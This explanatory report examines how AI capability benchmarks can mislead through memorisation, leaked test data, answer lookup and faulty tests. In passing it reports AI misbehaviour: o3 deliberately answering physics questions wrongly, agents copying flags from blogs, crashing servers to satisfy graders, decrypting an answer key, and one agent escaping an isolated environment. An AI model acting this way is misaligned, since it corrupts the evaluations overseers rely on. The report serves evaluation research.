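# Benchmark validity in AI capability evaluation: how fixes for memorisation and answer lookup create new problems

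## What a capability score should show, and the other ways to earn it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers, governments and customers use benchmarks to measure and compare AI systems. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, bugs to fix in real software or questions from a medical licensing exam. A program usually marks the answers, and the evaluator publishes a single number, such as "passed 60% of the tasks". People then treat that number as evidence of an ability. If the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, the number can affect whether a developer releases the system and with what precautions.

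A system can produce a right answer without the ability the task was meant to test. It may have memorised the answer during training, found it on the web during the test, or come across it in a file left on the test machine by mistake. Evaluators have remedies for all of these, but a test with every shortcut closed off can look very little like the situation people were worried about, in which a criminal has an internet connection and a fully trained model.

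*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the benchmark format to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which had funded a good deal of AI research that never delivered the promised results. In the late 1980s DARPA turned to narrow problems, with public data for building a solution and unseen data for scoring it. In MNIST, a famous benchmark from the 1990s, a program has to name the digit in a small grey image of handwriting, and current methods get about 99.87% right. Such benchmarks worked because the organisers could keep the scoring data away from the program. This is much harder with a large language model, because the training text includes vast numbers of web pages and hardly anyone outside the developer can check whether the test questions were among them.

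Many current tests evaluate agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human help. The software that supplies an agent's tools, instructions and limits during a test is called the harness. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard computer security exercise, the solver has to break into a practice system and copy out a hidden string of characters, called the flag. The grading program checks only whether the string is right, so an agent that finds the flag elsewhere gets the same mark as one that breaks in. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents got the flag from someone's blog.

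Official guidance deals mostly with how to run such tests. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that test AI, excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document.

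### From a pass mark to a threat

People who cite a score as a warning usually argue that the system passed certain tasks, so it has a certain capability, so it could help a particular actor do a particular harm. The last inference needs a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what skills, tools and access, and by what steps. For example, a person with a home internet connection, a chatbot subscription and no security training might want to copy patient records from a hospital. They would have to find a weak machine, get in, move to the right server and get the files out unnoticed.

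Even the modest conclusion that the system would do as well on more tasks of the same kind requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give a sufficient set: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Memorised questions violate the first condition. They add that weaker versions of the conditions are sometimes enough, but the margin of error may then grow considerably. Even the full conditions only support a claim about tasks drawn from that same population.

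*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). Performance exceeds competence when a system uses shortcuts, but many other factors can make it fall short. In evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the evaluation group METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should deliberately answer wrongly.

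A high score is better evidence of what a system can do than a low score is of what it cannot. A pass without a shortcut shows that the system can do the task at least some of the time, while a fail shows only that it did not do the task on this attempt, with these tools and this prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies this point to dangerous tasks, explaining that results depend so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

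Even a real capability may not lead to harm. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. A benchmark for a dangerous skill has the same weakness and others. It may test getting into the hospital's network but not getting the files out. It may assume a user who can understand an error message. Or the person in the threat model might have managed just as well with a search engine, in which case the system has the capability but gives no uplift, meaning improvement over what that person could do with the resources they already have.

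A score can also understate what a system can do. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that cybersecurity agents keep improving as they use more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), with a roughly similar gain from each of several tenfold increases. An attacker with money and patience may therefore get more out of a system than an evaluator on a fixed budget did.

### Construct validity

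Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) followed four years of work by an American Psychological Association committee on what testers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests are simple to check. An employer who gives applicants a block-handling test only needs to find out whether high scorers become good workers. A test of anxiety or intelligence has no such outside measure to check against. It is meant to measure a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software is also a construct, although here the attribute belongs to a machine rather than a person.

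Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation itself needs no interpretation. But if the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it might measure academic ambition instead. The tester then has to look for results that one interpretation predicts and the other does not, for example by checking whether the scores agree with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense, whether they differ between diagnosed groups of patients in the expected order, and whether they are unrelated to social class and career plans. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports the claim that the score reflects the attribute, and Cronbach and Meehl insist that testers state that degree rather than simply pronounce a test valid.

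Some of Cronbach and Meehl's advice applies to AI testing almost unchanged. On coaching, they repeat a distinction from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. A test should respond to coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but if coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. AI developers coach their systems on a very large scale, and *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes the result in similar terms: scores can improve while the capabilities behind them remain uncertain. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people take the test. An investigator who looked closely at a US Navy aptitude test found that it drew on two different abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. For an AI agent, the equivalent is reading the transcript, which records its messages, reasoning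 and tool use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, following a later line of work in educational testing, treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted. On this view, nobody can certify a benchmark once and for all. The evaluator states a conclusion, lists the conditions it needs, collects evidence for and against them, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A score from a test with web access may be poor evidence that a model can reason through a problem but decent evidence of what a person with a browser could get out of the model. Which of those matters depends on the threat model.

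Benchmark builders do only part of this work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks that remained. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks have a definition that most of the field would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Builders took all their items from easily available datasets for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of their items for another 27.0%. They offered any evidence of construct validity for 53.4%, and used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results for 16.0%.

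Convenient test items can make a score misleading even without cheating. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on old AIME problems is therefore a bad guide to performance with awkward numbers.

These counts rest on judgement calls. For the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the 16% figure would be too low even after correcting for any plausible amount of miscoding.

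Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, as their worked example, and call it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics. But its creators also present it as a test of reasoning, and the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well. Nobody has separated out how much each contributes. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the originals had got into training data. A model could therefore answer correctly from memory, on questions that were already an imperfect test of reasoning.

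### Control against realism

The obvious response to shortcuts is to control the test more tightly. Experimenters in education tried this decades ago, and Campbell and Stanley (1963) describe the drawback in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. They distinguish internal validity, which is whether the treatment (a new textbook, say) made the difference in this particular experiment, from external validity, which is how far the result carries over to other people and settings. They consider an experiment impossible to interpret without internal validity, but write that the two are "frequently at odds" because a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other.

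In their explanation, a researcher who wants only the textbook to affect the marks might send half a class to a separate room with an unfamiliar teacher. The pupils notice and start to guess what the experimenter wants, or put on a performance, so the result is no longer much of a guide to an ordinary lesson.

The conflict is not inevitable, and Campbell and Stanley describe a study that largely escaped it. In 1958 a researcher named Page tested whether written comments on exam papers help pupils do better next time. Seventy-four teachers in 12 school systems gave their usual exams, rolled a specially marked die to decide which pupils would get comments, and measured the effect with the next scheduled exam. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils knew that an experiment was going on. Campbell and Stanley admit that few teaching methods can be tested this way. Hiding a test inside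 ordinary work is harder still when the ability being tested is breaking into hospitals.

AI researchers have borrowed the two terms and broadened them. Kirgis and colleagues use internal validity for the inference from score to capability, and external validity for the inference from capability to use in the world. Usage is not settled. Kirgis and colleagues count shortcuts as a threat to internal validity, while a November 2025 background page from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, discusses them as a problem of external validity. The classification also depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight cap on tokens is a problem of internal validity if the evaluator claims to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks. If the claim concerns only this agent under this cap, the cap affects external validity instead, because it may limit how far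 the result generalises.

Cutting off internet access stops an agent from copying the flag from a blog, but the attacker in the threat model has internet access. It also removes the advantage of an agent that is good at finding and using documentation. Another problem is that a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and then behave differently from how it would in use.

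### Five ways for the answer to arrive

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) begins with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. The paper defines contamination as information about the answer that reaches the system by some route other than the ability being tested. Earlier authors had mostly classified contamination by how to detect it, but this paper classifies it by which remedy fails against it. The scheme is easiest to understand by following an evaluator who tries one remedy after another.

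The evaluator starts with a public benchmark. A developer's web crawl picks up the questions and answers, and the model trains on them. This is *direct* contamination, a term that also covers paraphrased or translated questions in the training data. The remedy is to keep the test private.

An evaluator might write a private test on clinical genetics using published case reports. Even if no questions leak, a model trained on those reports can recall the link between symptoms and gene without working it out. Angulo and colleagues call this *derivative* contamination and suspect it is endemic in law, cybersecurity and other expert fields, where the facts have to be public before anyone can write a question about them. The evaluator can respond by tracking sources and writing questions whose answers no single document contains.

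In the next test, the model must predict, from older evidence, which gene causes a disease. That evidence doesn't contain the answer, but scientists found the gene before the model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. The model therefore recalls the discovery instead of predicting it. This is *temporal* contamination. Checks for overlapping text don't catch it, since the question may be new. Asking about matters that were still unresolved at the cutoff avoids the problem.

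Even when the questions are new, private and about recent events, a model may pass because it knows the pattern. Angulo and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models that scored highly on newly written mathematics problems often failed when the experimenters changed the names or numbers, or added a clause that didn't affect the answer. For this *distributional* type, they want evaluators to choose a set of such changes in advance and report the scores on the original and altered questions side by side, but they set no threshold for an acceptable gap between the two.

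None of this helps against the last type, *acquired* contamination, in which the model gets the answer during the test. A coding agent that has to fix a bug can look through the project's version history and copy the fix that a programmer made later. It can also search the web for the benchmark. In the most extreme variant, it breaks out of an environment that was supposed to have no outside connection. The evidence cited for this is a single incident from July 2026, which shows that it can happen but not how often. The remedies are to clean up the environment, isolate it, read the transcripts and monitor the boundary from outside.

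Angulo and colleagues' central claims are that each type survives at least the characteristic remedy for the one before, and that a private test set prevents only the first. The second claim is partly true by definition, because they class a case as direct rather than derivative if holding the benchmark back would have prevented it. It is also slightly too strong. An agent's web search cannot turn up a test set that has never been online, so secrecy gives some protection against acquired answers for as long as it lasts. The claim is still a useful warning against treating "private" as a guarantee. However well the evaluator guards the questions, an agent can find the answer in the test environment, and a model can have memorised the source documents.

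The distributional type is the shakiest of the five. Angulo and colleagues concede that in practice it looks much like an ordinary failure of construct validity, and differs only in its cause, which is patterns that are over-represented in training data. Whether familiarity counts against a system depends on the claim. Skill with familiar patterns is what the evaluator should measure if the threat model concerns hospitals that run well-known software with well-known flaws, but it can make a system look more dangerous than it is if the concern is flaws that nobody has seen before. Angulo and colleagues allow for this in principle, since they treat prior exposure as contamination only where it replaces the ability that the evaluator claims to measure.

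The scheme deliberately excludes evaluation awareness and grader gaming, because neither involves information about the answer. Grader gaming means getting a passing mark from the scoring program without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports examples from CAISI's own tests. On some cybersecurity tasks, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server but instead crashed it with a generic flood of traffic or requests, which the grader accepted. Hamin and Edelman use "cheating" for any case in which a model exploits the gap between what a task should measure and how its authors built it, including looking up answers. A test could therefore be free of all five types of contamination and still give an inflated score.

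No one has yet shown that the five types cover every case, either. Angulo and colleagues say they have not tried the scheme on documented cases from a broad set of benchmarks. In the accompanying audit, two outside coders often disagreed about whether the acquired type applied to an evaluation at all. For now, the scheme works best as a list of questions to ask about a score.

### What a mixed score leaves open

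Suppose an evaluator asks those questions, reads the transcripts of a 100-task test, and finds that an agent passed 60 tasks, 30 of them by an unintended route such as copying a published solution. The pass rate is 60%. The solve rate, which counts only passes with no sign of an unintended route, is 30%. This leaves open how many tasks the agent could have solved unaided.

The agent's unaided ability on this test depends on how it would have done on the 30 tasks where it copied the solution, and the test gives no direct evidence about that. The figure could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed all of them, to 60%, if it would have solved them all and copied because copying was quicker.

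To get a single number, one has to assume something. Write *s* for the pass rate, *q* for the share of all tasks that the agent passed by an unintended route, and *c* for its success rate on the remaining tasks. Then

s = q + (1 − q)c

With the figures above, 0.60 = 0.30 + 0.70*c*, so *c* is about 0.43. The agent solved 30 of the 70 tasks that it did not pass by copying. If we report 43% as its unaided ability on the whole test, we assume that the copied tasks were no easier or harder for it than the rest.

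That assumption could be wrong in either direction. An agent may look for a solution when it gets stuck, in which case the copied tasks are the hard ones. If it could have solved only 10% of them unaided, the overall figure is 33%. But published solutions may be most plentiful for well-known beginners' exercises. If the agent could have solved 80% of the copied tasks unaided, the figure is 54%. An evaluator can check by rerunning those 30 tasks with the shortcut blocked, as long as blocking it does not also remove something the agent legitimately needs.

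Cronbach and Meehl expected no better from psychological tests. They imagine a creativity test whose scores correlate 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which is irrelevant to creativity as they define it. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. The relevant part therefore seems to be between 36% and 84%, and they suggest more studies to narrow this range.

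The range from 30% to 60% assumes that the transcripts revealed every unintended route and that the model couldn't do the 40 tasks it failed. Either assumption could be wrong. A memorised answer leaves no web search in the transcript, and if 10 of the 30 apparently honest passes came from memory, the floor drops to 20%. If broken tools caused some of the failures, the ceiling is above 60%.

Shortcuts cause the most trouble when scores are used to compare systems. Suppose a second agent passes 50 of the same 100 tasks and never uses a shortcut. Its pass rate is lower than the first agent's (50% against 60%), but its solve rate is higher (50% against 30%). The formula also puts it ahead, by 50% to 43%, but the first agent's range runs from 30% to 60%, so the test cannot settle which agent is more capable. A leaderboard that ranks by pass rate will still put the first agent on top. NIST's background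 page warns that loopholes in effect penalise the models that keep closest to the intent of the instructions.

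## Memorised test questions and removing them from training

A transcript may not show that an answer was memorised, so developers search the training data for test questions before training starts and delete any they find. This process, called decontamination, catches most exact copies but misses most rewordings.

### How test questions get into the data

The most obvious way for test questions to enter training data is through web crawls. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) is a shared register of evidence about particular models and training sets. It has 432 entries that report contamination, 317 of them for test sets. Any overlap counts as contamination, so some entries may involve only a few questions.

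Deleting the original files leaves copies in other forms. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, mention paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. CodeAlpaca, for example, is a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model. HumanEval is a test made up of 164 problems that involve writing short Python functions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found reworded versions of 21 of these problems in CodeAlpaca. One match is an exercise to write a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This exercise is so standard that two people could easily have written it independently, so it is hard to say whether anything leaked.

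Other leaks are mistakes. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the fully public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated small models to measure how much leaked test questions can raise scores. They mixed 657 grade-school mathematics problems, half of the GSM8K test set, into general training material. One of the models, LLaMA2-7B, scored 20.2% on GSM8K after training on the general material alone, 40.5% after one exposure to the test problems, and 80.0% after five. On a separate set of mathematics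 problems, the same three versions scored 21.0%, 26.7% and 23.7%. Five exposures therefore added about 60 points on GSM8K but fewer than 3 on the separate set. Five exposures to paraphrased problems had a smaller effect, but still raised the GSM8K score to 46.5%.

### Matching words, then matching meaning

The usual first step is to cut each test question into overlapping runs of words, known as n-grams, and search the training data for the same runs. OpenAI treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. The developer then deletes the matching passage or the whole document.

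Searching training data for runs of words shared with test questions is fast and simple, but it misses lightly edited questions. A well-known GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". In Yang and colleagues' reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". Janet uses the eggs in the same way and the answer doesn't change, but a search for shared ten-word runs finds no match. The search can also match unrelated questions, as it did with two algebra questions that both offered the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

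A developer can match by meaning instead. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer then chooses how similar two texts must be to count as a match, but no single threshold works for every subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 could pick out reworded abstract algebra questions but missed many in sociology, while a threshold of 0.4 wrongly flagged many algebra questions.

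Their own tool uses embeddings to fetch the few training passages closest to each test question, then asks a strong language model whether any of them is really the same question. They tried the methods on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and scored them on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Word matching scored 0 on every set of reworded questions. The new tool scored between 0.94 and 1, including on questions translated into Chinese. An English embedding model did well on English rewordings but scored below 0.2 on the translations.

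Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on reworded test sets that word matching could not detect. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and its GSM8K score from 28.7% to 95.3%. A coding version of the same size went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4, then the leading model, got 67.0%. These figures are weak evidence of what accidental leaks do to scores, because the MMLU models went through the reworded test 16 times. They do show that a small model can match the score of a far stronger one without the standard check detecting the reworded questions.

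A developer can also score the matched and unmatched questions separately, without deleting anything. OpenAI did this for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), found mostly small differences in both directions, and concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results. If the matching missed reworded copies of the "clean" questions in the training data, both groups had an unfair advantage, and the difference between their scores would understate it.

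Paraphrased test questions can enter training data by accident, as in a case from July 2026. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, had built a training dataset of paraphrased questions from 25 benchmarks, and meant to use only the portions released for training. Their program selected files by label. One of the benchmarks was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a search engine. GPQA has no training portion, but its publishers released the whole test under the default label "train". The dataset therefore contained paraphrases of the GPQA test in English and machine-translated German, as the developers disclose in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

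The leak was not apparent from the model's scores during training. Over the final phase, its score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a smaller gain than the 18.3 points it made on HumanEval. The final score was also far below the top result of 95.45% on the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, a testing company that has stopped running new models on the benchmark. Outsiders found the leak by reading the published dataset. The developers withdrew their GPQA results and found the same labelling error for three other benchmarks, on which they had reported no scores. To address the cause, they now check every source against a list drawn from the original publications. They also screen training data for word sequences shared with benchmarks, but this would probably have missed the leak because the questions were paraphrased or translated.

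### Looking for memories from the outside

Most evaluators cannot search the training data, so they question the model. The simplest method is to give it the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. In an example from *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), the coding model WizardCoder was given the opening lines of a benchmark's data file and wrote out the next entries. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several variations. An evaluator can blank out a name and ask for it, or hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Knowing the subject doesn't help much in guessing which wrong option the question's author chose, so a correct answer suggests memorisation. Another method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one.

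Some probes measure a model's confidence rather than its recall. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, add example questions to the prompt. The examples usually make a model more confident on unfamiliar material, but can make it less confident on a dataset it was trained on.

Song and colleagues had a model answer 100 multiple-choice questions after other copies of the same model had deleted parts, rewritten the rest and added noise. Several models sometimes scored higher when the questions were garbled than when a single copy passed them on intact. Song and colleagues think the fragments reactivated memories of the benchmark. They may be right, but several rewrites may simply restate a question more helpfully than one faithful copy does. The sample of 100 questions is also small.

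Evaluators also compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A drop on the newer questions suggests memorisation, though the newer questions may instead be harder or cover different subjects. Tests of memorisation detectors have had the same problem. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for these tests, the "seen" and "unseen" texts come from different dates. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a finding that a program with no access to the language model could tell the two groups apart quite well from topic and style alone.

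If a model reproduces an arbitrary detail that the prompt didn't contain, it was almost certainly trained on the text. Reproducing easily predicted text is weaker evidence, since a good model can do that without having been trained on it. Even if the model has memorised the text, the evaluator still has to show that this helped with the task.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. The model may have misinterpreted an unusual request, and *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) criticises instruction-based probes for treating such failures as a sign that nothing was memorised. A model that learned a reworded question would not be expected to complete the original word for word. Research reviewed in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) suggests that statistical signals are often weak in modern models and can change with small differences in wording. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark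 Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most existing detectors did little better than chance on some reasoning models that they had deliberately contaminated. A negative result therefore mostly rules out verbatim recall under the prompts that the evaluator tried.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. One set of hidden tests then checks that the issue is resolved, and another checks that everything else still works. Many of the original tasks were unclear or had unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and kept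 500. Those 500 became SWE-bench Verified, which most leading developers used to report progress in coding.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, the tests for one task about the code checker pylint require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't give that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but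 its tests cover three.

The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score roughly 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. That left about 3 percentage points for legitimate improvement, regardless of what the models had memorised.

The faults also exposed contamination by accident. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which account for about six points of the total score. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a correct guess that it was introduced around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark, and a human Django expert might know it too, but this knowledge still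 let the model pass a test that a correct solution could fail.

OpenAI then looked for memorised tasks more widely. For every task, it used GPT-5 to question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. It used another model to rate how much task-specific information the answers contained. Because GPT-5 had access to the official fix, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5's questions had revealed too much.

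All three models had memorised at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the official code change from a snippet saying that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Most of this change can be inferred from the snippet, but it also covers a missing password, which the snippet doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for a fix in the astronomy package Astropy and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, down to the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone. The last two cases are hard to explain without exposure to the project's code or to the benchmark.

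The published evidence doesn't show how much memorisation raised any model's score. OpenAI gives examples of tasks that models remembered, but not the share each model remembered. It also reports, without figures, that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. It goes too far in concluding that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in software development. The audit shows that nobody can tell how much of a gain reflects better ability, which is enough reason to stop quoting the scores.

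OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged, and they judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a final human check, found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

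Over eight months, the best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes could account for most of this, since the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain some of it, and so could memorisation. The second audit reports no new probes for memorisation, so these explanations can't be separated. The less contaminated benchmark also had faulty tests, at about twice the rate of the one it replaced.

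### Near-duplicates

A training example can also teach a model to solve a test question without being a copy or paraphrase of it. Spiesberger and colleagues count two items as semantic duplicates if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, and they call training on such duplicates soft contamination. For example, one test problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list (turns a list of lists into one plain list). A training example that does the same job with different code counts as a duplicate.

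The search covered about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data, including 1% of the general training text and everything used in the later stages. Embeddings were used to find the closest candidates for each test item, then a language model judged whether they were duplicates and a stronger one checked the positives. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The filters that major developers have described removed very few of these pairs. No single filter caught more than 6.5%, and all of them together caught 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. However, the Olmo team had already run its own filter, which may have removed some of the duplicates that were easier to detect.

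Spiesberger and colleagues regard their counts as minimums because they searched only part of the data, but false matches inflate those counts. When they checked the first judge by hand, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. The second check should remove many of these false matches. The MBPP result is fairly safe in any case, since about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates. The exact figure for CodeForces is more doubtful.

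They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The results below include MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories.

| Training material | Change on items with duplicates in training | Change on the benchmark's other items | Change on a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, MBPP | +16.6 points | +2.4 | −6.1 (HumanEval) |
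| Near-duplicates, MBPP | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 (HumanEval) |
| Exact copies, MuSR | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 (TrueDetective) |
| Near-duplicates, MuSR (newly generated stories) | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 (TrueDetective) |

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems mainly improved scores on those problems, as one would expect from memorisation. With MuSR, scores rose across the whole benchmark, including on items with no duplicate in the training data, but scores on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. A comparison of leaked and unleaked questions, like the one for GPT-4, would not detect it because both groups improve. The evidence that the skill didn't transfer is weak. Olmo 3 was scoring 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gets about 24%, so a modest gain in reasoning might not have shown up. On ZebraLogic, near-duplicates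 barely helped, and one mixture of alterations lowered the score by more than 8 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a lower rate of duplication, which they based on MBPP. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP problem were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They trained three models on data that included near-duplicates of 125 MuSR items, at that rate for each item. After ten passes through the data, the models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on the other 125 items than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The rate is also less realistic for MuSR than it sounds, because it comes from elementary Python exercises, which are very common, whereas the team found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data.

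### When is it just learning?

A natural reply is that learning from similar problems is ordinary learning. A programmer who has flattened many lists isn't cheating when an interviewer asks them to flatten another. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a version of this objection. They suggest that perhaps developers should bring every common task into the training data, and that the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks matters less than people think. They accept this as a legitimate aim. But developers who pursue it should admit that their training and test data are no longer separate, and good performance on tasks close to familiar examples may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

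It is difficult to define contamination by how closely a training question resembles a test question. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training problem and a test problem with the same structure but different names and ages, and they leave open whether that counts as contamination. Asking whether the developer was allowed to use the material doesn't help much either, because permitted training can also produce a gain that is mostly limited to one test. GSM8K comes with official training problems that anyone may use. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on them, it scored 14.8 points higher on GSM8K than the version trained on general material alone, but only 3.6 points higher on other mathematics problems.

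As with coaching pupils, a better way to draw the line is to compare how far the improvement carries over to other tasks with what the evaluator wants to claim. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by more than it raised the MBPP score, so it is reasonable to say that the model got better at short Python exercises. Both benchmarks consist of short exercises, so the result doesn't support a claim about maintaining large programs. For MuSR, even a claim about reasoning through similar stories needs better evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers always report the main benchmark alongside a related one on which the model already scores well above chance. Outsiders can make that comparison too, but only the developer can retrain a model without the suspect material to see what difference it made.

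## Private, newly written and altered questions

Evaluators who cannot clean a model's training data can still keep their questions secret, write new ones after the training cutoff, or alter old ones so that a memorised answer no longer fits. Each method blocks some memorised answers. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in the test, scores on new questions are hard to compare with scores on old ones, and an altered question may test something different from the original.

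### Secret questions and public sources

An evaluator usually builds a private test set by publishing a few sample questions, keeping the rest off the web so that crawlers cannot collect them, and running the models itself. Some benchmark builders put an encrypted answer key online instead, but a model has decrypted one during a test.

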